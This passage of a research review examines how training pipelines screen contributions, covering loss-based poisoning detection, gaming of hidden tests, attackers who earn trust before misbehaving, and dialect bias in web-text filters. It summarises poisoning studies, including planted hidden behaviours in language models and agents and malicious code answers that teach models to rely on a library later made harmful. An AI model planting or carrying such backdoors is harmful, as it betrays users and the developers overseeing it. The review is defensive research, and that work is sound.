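Loss is also an unreliable guide. Models usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so the examples with the lowest loss after training are mostly poisoned. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses this pattern to find poisoned examples, but reports that some clean examples have equally low losses and that no fixed cut-off separates the two groups precisely. A filter that prefers low-loss text could favour poisoned examples if the model that computes the loss has already trained on them.

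Because no filter is likely to catch every document, Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and checking an agent's actions before it takes them. Relying on trusted sources means giving up a lot of anonymous web text. Checking actions slows the agent down and doesn't protect a model that only writes text.

### Known test data

A contributor who knows the validation examples can train on them. The resulting update lowers the loss on those examples but may not improve the model on anything else. The usual remedy is to keep the examples secret or, as in Zeno, to draw them after the updates arrive.

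Contributors can learn a little about the hidden examples from every score the organiser publishes, so the organiser has to replace the examples from time to time, and new labelled ones cost money. Contributors can also pass by luck if they try often enough. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing a noisy test, someone who submits 20 different ones has a 64% chance that at least one passes. Limiting the number of attempts prevents this only if the same person can't return under another name.

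Hiding the answers also does little to stop contributors who can work them out. Blagoev and colleagues repeated two of their attacks with a malicious participant that had to guess the correct answers using the trained model, and the attacks worked about as well as before. The free rider in *ACE* did not know the server's validation data or its own scores either. A hidden test makes it hard to fit the test data, but these contributors passed without doing so, because their answers and updates met the test's criteria.

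### Good behaviour that ends once trust is earned

Many systems give more influence to contributors with a good record. This makes sense if past behaviour predicts future behaviour, but an attacker can behave well until the record is worth exploiting.

FedDMC keeps a running average of past verdicts on each contributor, so one with a long clean record can misbehave for several rounds before being excluded. If the average keeps 80% of its old value each round and the limit is 0.5, a newcomer is excluded after one flag, but a contributor with a long clean record is excluded only after four in a row. If it kept only 70%, two flags in a row would be enough. The organiser would catch a sudden change sooner, but would also exclude a reliable contributor after two rounds of bad luck.

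Another approach is to limit how far any contributor can move the shared model in one round, regardless of the contributor's record. In Fairis, the server shortens every update to a maximum length $C$, so a contributor with weight $w$ can move the model by at most $wC$. Trivedi and colleagues set $C$ so that about 90% of honest updates in a trial run would not need shortening. In the experiments, the server shortened 9% to 31% of honest updates, depending on the weighting rule. A trusted attacker can still do a little harm in each round, and planting a behaviour may not require a long update.

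Excluding the attacker afterwards doesn't repair the model. The organiser can return to a copy saved before the attack, but that also discards the honest contributions made since then. Training on clean data slowly weakened one of the hidden behaviours that Souly and colleagues planted, but hardly affected the one in the agents.

Some contributions become harmful only after the organiser has accepted them. In *Hail to the Thief*, the malicious programming answers taught the models to use an outside software library. The library can be harmless when the judge reads the answer, and its owner can make it harmful later. Allowing only approved versions of approved libraries prevents this, but someone has to review each new version, and honest programmers lose access to useful tools in the meantime.

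### Gaming and honest optimisation

A contributor can get a higher score than their contribution deserves without cheating. A writer who adopts the style of an encyclopedia because readers like it may get a better FineWeb-Edu grade for the same information. A hospital told to discard records on which the model has a high loss may discard those of its rarest patients. The problem in both cases is the score, since the contributors are openly doing what it rewards.

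Gaming involves deception. The free rider in *ACE* presents an estimate as the result of training, and the malicious participant in *Hail to the Thief* hides content that the others would reject if they noticed it. To identify gaming, an organiser can ask whether the contributor could describe its method openly and still expect the contribution to be accepted.

A contribution alone may not be enough to tell whether the contributor meant harm. A long, correct answer may come from someone who wants to waste other people's computing power or from a model that reasons at length. In the Fairis experiments on the Adult dataset, the honest contributors had worse fairness scores than the malicious one in all but the strongest attack, so treating a bad score as proof of bad intent would have meant accusing honest contributors.

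Gaming and honest optimisation need different remedies. Deposits, audits and bans can deter gaming, but they punish honest contributors for following the rules, and a ban on the hospital would also remove its remaining data. Secrecy makes a score harder to game, but it also keeps honest contributors from finding out what the organiser wants. When the score is at fault, the organiser should change it, for example by testing each group of patients separately, and announce the change.

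Some forecasters misreport only because the organiser's cut-off penalises honest reports. Changing the payment rule would remove their reason to misreport, whereas a fine would mean they were penalised whether they reported honestly or not.

Sometimes a contributor can game a score only by giving up most of the harm it could do. FairFed, an older rule that Trivedi and colleagues compared with Fairis, gives more weight to contributors whose fairness is close to the group's average. The researchers tested an attacker that trained its model to match that average. On German credit data, where the honest contributors were almost perfectly fair by their own measurements, the attacker's weight rose from 34.2% to 34.9%, but it had to give up about four-fifths of the unfairness it could otherwise have produced.

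## Legitimate contributions that get rejected

Rules that make a score harder to game can also exclude honest contributors. Most scores measure how closely a contribution resembles a reference, such as a trusted collection of text, the other updates in the round, or a validation set. A contribution may differ from the reference because it is faulty or malicious, or because it comes from people the reference doesn't represent.

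The same choice comes up in training itself. One way to combine the losses $\ell_i$ on $N$ examples is a tilted average, where the organiser picks the setting $t$:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{t\,\ell_i}\right)$$

If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. With $t = 1$ the tilted average is 3.67, so training concentrates on the odd example. With $t = -1$ it is 1.28, and training mostly ignores that example. *FedTilt* (2025) has a setting like $t$. In a small test with two contributors, a strongly negative value kept outliers from distorting the model, while a positive value magnified their influence. The same loss of 5 could come from a mislabelled scan, where a negative value is right, or from a rare disease, where a positive value is right.

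### A dialect in web text

Many African Americans speak African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" describes a habit. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language in 12 open collections of training text, using a classifier that estimates a document's dialect from its wording. The table shows some of the results.

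| Collection | Share of documents in African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| C4 without its block list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The share in RedPajama-v2 is 200 times the share in FineWeb-Edu, but the two collections differ in more than filtering. The RedPajama-v2 figure is also uncertain. It has a margin of ±0.09 percentage points, and the document counts published with it would give 0.39%.

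FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected for educational content, and its share of African American Language is about a thirtieth as large. Some of that drop reflects the kind of page, because a filter for educational pages removes casual conversation in any dialect. With C4, the only difference between the two versions compared is a block list, which removes every page that contains certain words. The list removed 37% of the documents in African American Language and less than 8% of all documents.

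However, the classifier makes many mistakes. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample from C4. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so the true shares are probably lower than those in the table. The ratios between collections are also uncertain, because a good filter should remove lists of search terms.

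Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters that detect language, toxicity or quality. They took 235,490 RedPajama-v2 pages that the classifier labeled African American Language and the same number that it labeled White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia and in the news. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including language and toxicity filters, were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their examples of good text.

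This result has the same weakness as the shares. The pages in the test had a classifier probability of at least 80%, a range in which the native speakers had confirmed fewer than a third of the C4 texts. Some filters may have given low scores to lists of names. The African American Language pages were also about a third shorter on average, and many filters favour long pages. The comparison used average scores, so it doesn't show how many pages a particular cut-off would reject.

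A second test used more reliable samples of conversation transcripts, hip hop lyrics and social media posts. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the other two kinds of text, and 12 were more likely to keep the posts than the lyrics. The test had no matching samples in mainstream English, so it compares genres rather than dialects. A stronger test would give the filters the same content in both dialects.

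### Earlier audits of text filters

Two earlier studies reached similar conclusions without having to guess anyone's dialect. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the filter for GPT-3's web text and applied it to US high school newspapers. Newspapers from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with an average score 1 percentage point higher, and an entirely urban county scored about 7 points higher than an entirely rural one. School and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

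The filter scored opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by 5 points. The scores did not match other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. On essays from an English exam, the question a student answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did.

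In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify their creators, then applied ten filters. One filter used a mixture of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as its reference. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, they removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. When they kept only the highest-scoring tenth, they kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. Filters that used Wikipedia as their reference favoured music and film, which might explain the two exceptions in *Data Caricatures*, since many texts there contained musicians' names.

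Filters meant only to detect English also removed pages from some regions more often than others. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as a page linked to Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained a translation or a few paragraphs in another language, and the filters sometimes misclassified product and place names as foreign text. Pages from Asia had the lowest scores on all four language filters even after Lucy and colleagues allowed for topic and length.

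These patterns follow from the likelihood-ratio score, which is low for any kind of text that is rarer in the reference set than on the ordinary web. Leaving a page out doesn't always hurt its author, because some people, as Lucy and colleagues note, would rather not have their writing in a training set.

### Honest updates under robust merging

The corresponding problem with updates is easier to measure, because researchers can run an experiment with no attackers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 20 honest contributors. Some digits were much rarer than others. They compared a version in which all contributors had a similar mixture of digits with one in which each had different digits. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which five of 25 contributors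 were malicious. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and centred clipping moves each update closer to a reference point before averaging.

| Merging rule | Similar data, no attackers | Uneven data, no attackers | Uneven data, copying attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
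| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

With uneven data, three of the four robust rules lost 8 to 17 percentage points even though every contributor was honest. The resulting models had learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest. If six contributors want to raise a parameter by 1 and five want to lower it by 1, the average is close to zero but the median is 1, so the five have no influence. If the same contributors are in the minority every round, the model never learns from them.

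The attackers in the last column all copied the updates of the same honest contributor. Each copy is a good update, so there is no fault for a filter to detect, but together the copies make that contributor's data look typical. Under this attack, all three rules that did badly without attackers did worse than the plain average.

Overall accuracy can hide such losses. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu found in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) that as contributors' data become less similar, bias and vulnerability to attack can worsen much more than accuracy does.

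In *RAB²-DEF*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera (2024) counted how often an accuracy-based filter rejected honest contributors with skewed data. When attackers changed labels, the filter rejected an average of about one of the five such contributors per round. In its worst rounds on two of the three datasets, it rejected all five. An alternative filter caught about as many attackers but rejected an average of only 0.1 to 0.2 such honest contributors per round.

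The alternative filter the researchers designed compares which parts of an image each contributor's model relies on, instead of comparing accuracy. Against attackers who planted hidden behaviour, it caught more attackers than the accuracy filter did (4.2 to 4.7 out of five, compared with 3.4 to 3.8) and rejected fewer honest contributors. A better score can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving a cut-off cannot do. However, the method needs thousands of test images on the server, and it might wrongly reject a hospital whose model relies on different parts of the image for a good reason, such as a different scanner.

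The contributors with skewed data also ended up with models that were 12 to 16 percentage points more accurate under the new filter. But Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues assumed that a rejected contributor has to use the model it trained on its own. The figure therefore measures how much accuracy a contributor loses without the shared model, and a server could reject a contributor's update and still send it that model.

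Evidence from real projects is scarce. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 121 papers and found that fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from their intended field, such as medicine. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) warns that robust methods can mistake updates from minority groups for attacks, but a digit that few contributors have examples of is only a rough stand-in for such a group.

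### Why an imitator gets the same score

Better scores can only partly prevent the rejection of legitimate contributions. Suppose ten contributors train a model with one parameter, and each contributor's loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and the value that suits its data. That value is 0 for nine contributors and 10 for the tenth. The best shared value is the average, 1, if the tenth contributor is honest, but 0 if it is an attacker.

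The server receives the same ten updates in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The safest answer is 0.5, which leaves the honest contributors' average loss 0.125 above its minimum whether or not the tenth contributor is honest. Further rounds don't help because they add no information about that contributor.

More generally, let $\delta$ be the share of contributors who may be malicious and $d$ the distance between the two preferred values. The best shared value is either 0 or $\delta d$, so the safest answer is off by $\delta d/2$ and its excess loss is $\delta^2 d^2/8$. If the unusual contributors are honest, the variance of the honest gradients is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)d^2$, so for small $\delta$ the excess loss is about $\delta\zeta^2/8$.

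Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version. For any training method, there are cases in which

$$\text{expected excess loss} \ge \text{constant} \times \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ describes how sharply the loss curves (it is 1 in the example). This floor rises in proportion to the share of attackers, and it quadruples when the differences between honest contributors double.

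The same reasoning applies to any score that depends only on the submitted updates. Hospital E, the specialist centre for inherited heart disease, sent the update (−3, 7). An intruder who sent the same update would have received the same score. The server can treat the two differently only if it has information other than the updates.

Sometimes it has that information. In an open training run, the organiser holds all the training data and can test any update on them. The floor also disappears if one model can fit every honest contributor's data at once. Their gradients then all shrink towards zero as training succeeds, so an attacker who keeps sending large ones stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues consider that condition realistic for large models. It could hold for hospital E if a large enough model can learn both kinds of patient, but not if two hospitals give the same scan different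 diagnoses.

### Averaging in small groups before screening

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called bucketing, which adds little computation. In each round, the server divides the updates at random into groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies Krum or the median to the averages. This reduces the expected squared difference between two honest inputs by a factor of $s$, so unusual updates stand out less. If hospitals E and B form a group of two, for instance, their average is half as far from B's update as E's update is.

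With groups of two, accuracy on uneven data without attackers rose from 89.9% to 93.3% for Krum, from 80.4% to 95.6% for the median and from 82.6% to 97.3% for the geometric median. Against the copying attackers, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 91.2% for the geometric median but reached only 53.2% for Krum.

Grouping lets one attacker spoil a whole group. Five attackers among 25 contributors are only 20%, but when contributors are paired, they can spoil five of 13 groups, or 38%. Krum's guarantee holds only if fewer than a quarter of its inputs are bad, so it did not cover this experiment. Grouping also removes the individual scores that a payment rule or a strike counter needs. An honest contributor paired with an attacker loses its influence for the round.

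### Separate cut-offs

An organiser can also compare each contribution only with others of its kind, as the developers of Olmo 3 did when they ranked web pages within topics. Doing this for dialects requires a reliable way to recognise them, but the classifier in *Data Caricatures* was wrong more than half the time. Gururangan and colleagues also argue that tracking authors' backgrounds on a large scale would be a form of surveillance.

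Small groups cause a different problem for updates. Suppose the server limits each update to 1.5 times the median size in its group. Hospital E is the only specialist centre, so the size of its own update is the median and the update always passes. Updates from an intruder who registered as the only children's hospital would always pass for the same reason.

Talukder, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Clients*, give every contributor its own cut-off. The server announces a general limit $\phi$, based on the median training loss and the spread of the losses in the previous round. Each contributor then calculates an index $H$ between 0 and 1, which is high if its data cover few classes or cover them unevenly, and takes part only if its loss under the shared model is at most

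$$\Phi = \phi\,(1 - \beta H)$$

The formula sets a stricter limit for contributors with unusual data, although the paper describes it as making room for them. With $\phi = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $H = 0.8$, the personal limit is 0.76, so a contributor with a loss of 0.9 meets the general limit but exceeds its personal one.

The adjustment could still improve the model. On handwritten characters, with 30% of contributors holding corrupted data, accuracy was 76% without it, 78% at $\beta = 0.45$ and 74% at $\beta = 0.9$. One possible reason for the improvement is that corrupted data with few classes can have a low loss, which a stricter limit catches. At the best setting, the system excluded about 37% of contributors, so even if it caught every bad one, it also rejected about a tenth of the good ones.

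### A personal model for each contributor

If no shared model suits everybody, each contributor can keep its own version. In Ditto, a well-known method of this kind, contributor $k$ looks for parameters $v$ that minimise

$$L_k(v) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v - \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term is the loss on the contributor's own data, and the second keeps $v$ near the shared model $\theta$. In the one-parameter example, suppose the server rejects the tenth contributor and sets $\theta$ to 0. The tenth contributor's personal value is then 5 with $\lambda = 1$ and 8 with $\lambda = 0.25$, which is closer to 10, the value that minimizes the loss on its own data.

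This lets the server keep a strict filter while hospital E still gets a usable model. But the other hospitals learn nothing from E, so a young patient with inherited heart disease who goes to hospital A does not benefit. A personal model also needs enough local data, and the skewed contributors in *RAB²-DEF* did badly when they trained alone. *FedAA* (2024) learns how much weight to give each contributor in a shared model, and reports better accuracy than Ditto with comparable fairness.

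### FUSE

Some systems give more influence to contributors on whose data the model performs poorly. Each contributor multiplies its update by its loss, so a loss of 2 makes an update four times as long as a loss of 0.5 would. A filter that rejects long updates then rejects those from the contributors the system was meant to help.

FUSE, a method from October 2026, tries to tell the two apart. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, give the server 20 trusted examples of each class. A round works like this:

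1. The server calculates the update that each class would produce by itself.
2. It describes every submitted update as a mixture of these, with no negative amounts.
3. It rejects updates whose amounts add up to far more than the median total.
4. It uses its remaining rejections on the updates that fit such a mixture worst.

Sun and colleagues tested this with ten honest contributors and four attackers per round, a limit of four rejections, and seven kinds of attack. H-nobs is a filter based on size, and BOBA is an older filter based on mixtures. In each cell, the first number is the share of honest updates that the filter rejected, counting only the fifth with the highest loss, and the second is the share of attackers' updates that it rejected.

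| Data | H-nobs | BOBA | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.0% / 63.3% | 0.3% / 27.1% | 0.2% / 98.7% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 35.7% / 61.1% | 5.6% / 36.8% | 1.7% / 96.1% |
| Characters (EMNIST) | 24.0% / 66.1% | 0.0% / 14.3% | 0.0% / 99.8% |
| News articles (AGNews) | 22.2% / 68.6% | 0.0% / 29.7% | 9.7% / 85.7% |

FUSE did much better overall, but on news articles it caught every attacker in six of the attacks and none in the seventh. In the seventh, it rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates, which accounts for its entire 9.7% average across the seven attacks. A filter that must reject a set number of updates will reject honest ones when it can't find the attackers.

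The same thing happens when an organiser overestimates the number of attackers. In one test on digits, Sun and colleagues kept the limit at four but cut the real number of attackers to zero. In the worst case, the share of influence that high-loss contributors kept fell from 84% to 61%. Accuracy hardly changed, so an organiser who watched only accuracy would have missed this.

Without attackers, FUSE was 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best alternative on three of the four datasets. An attacker who knew the method and sent plausible mixtures reduced accuracy on photographs from 82.4% to 65.6%. The mathematical guarantees require that contributors differ only in how often each class occurs. They would cover a hospital with more sick patients than the others, but not hospital E, whose scans look different even when the diagnosis is the same.

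### Second chances and appeals

An appeal can supply the information that an update lacks. Hospital E could explain whom it treats, and it could also provide a few test cases with the patients' consent or let an auditor visit. To appeal, it first has to know that the server rejected its update and why. The filter in *RAB²-DEF* can help because it produces pictures of what each model relies on. For a handwritten zero, the honest contributors' pictures roughly followed the outline of the digit, even when a contributor had skewed data, while the attackers' pictures were scattered. A reviewer could look at such a picture before confirming a rejection.

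Researchers have published little about how well appeals work in these systems. Attackers can appeal too, so the reviewer has to check the evidence as well as the explanation. People who write web pages can hardly appeal, since they don't know that their pages went through a filter. Organisers could instead ask people who know a dialect or a subject to review a random sample of rejected pages.

Such reviews work better for some questions than others. In *Data Caricatures*, the three native speakers agreed fairly well on whether a text contained features of the dialect (0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed much less on whether a language model should produce such a text (0.19), and no better than chance on whether the text reinforced stereotypes. An organiser who let one reviewer decide either of the last two questions would mostly be recording that person's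 opinion.

Excluded contributors can get a second chance automatically, without a reviewer. Talukder and colleagues let them take part some of the time, such as in 10% of rounds, or after a set number of exclusions. They found that corrupted data and very unusual data had similar losses early in training, but the losses on corrupted data later became clearly higher. This is a good reason not to exclude anyone permanently in the first rounds. But bad contributors also get the second chance, and accuracy fell when the researchers made it too generous.

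### The case for strict filters

Unusual contributors also need protection from attackers, because a ruined model would be useless to them too. In the *RAB²-DEF* experiments, when attackers sent random parameters, plain averaging produced models with about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. With the accuracy filter, the models reached 86% to 97%, although the filter sometimes rejected honest contributors.

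Lenient filters can also fail. BOBA rejected almost no honest contributors with high loss, but it let through most of the attackers, and under one attack the accuracy of the model trained with it fell to 11% on photographs.

Strict text filters also have benefits. FineWeb-Edu's filter improved models' answers to school science questions, and C4's block list removed many texts that native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped. These speakers still judged 28.9% of the remaining African American Language texts inappropriate for a language model to produce. Including more of this text would therefore not guarantee that the data better represents how people speak.

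The benchmark gains are real, but they measure only what the benchmarks cover. Deas and colleagues point out that common language benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a developer who chooses a filter by its benchmark results cannot see how much filtering out the dialect harms the model's performance on it. Adding a test on natural conversations in the dialect would let the developer compare that harm with the gain on science questions before setting the cut-off.
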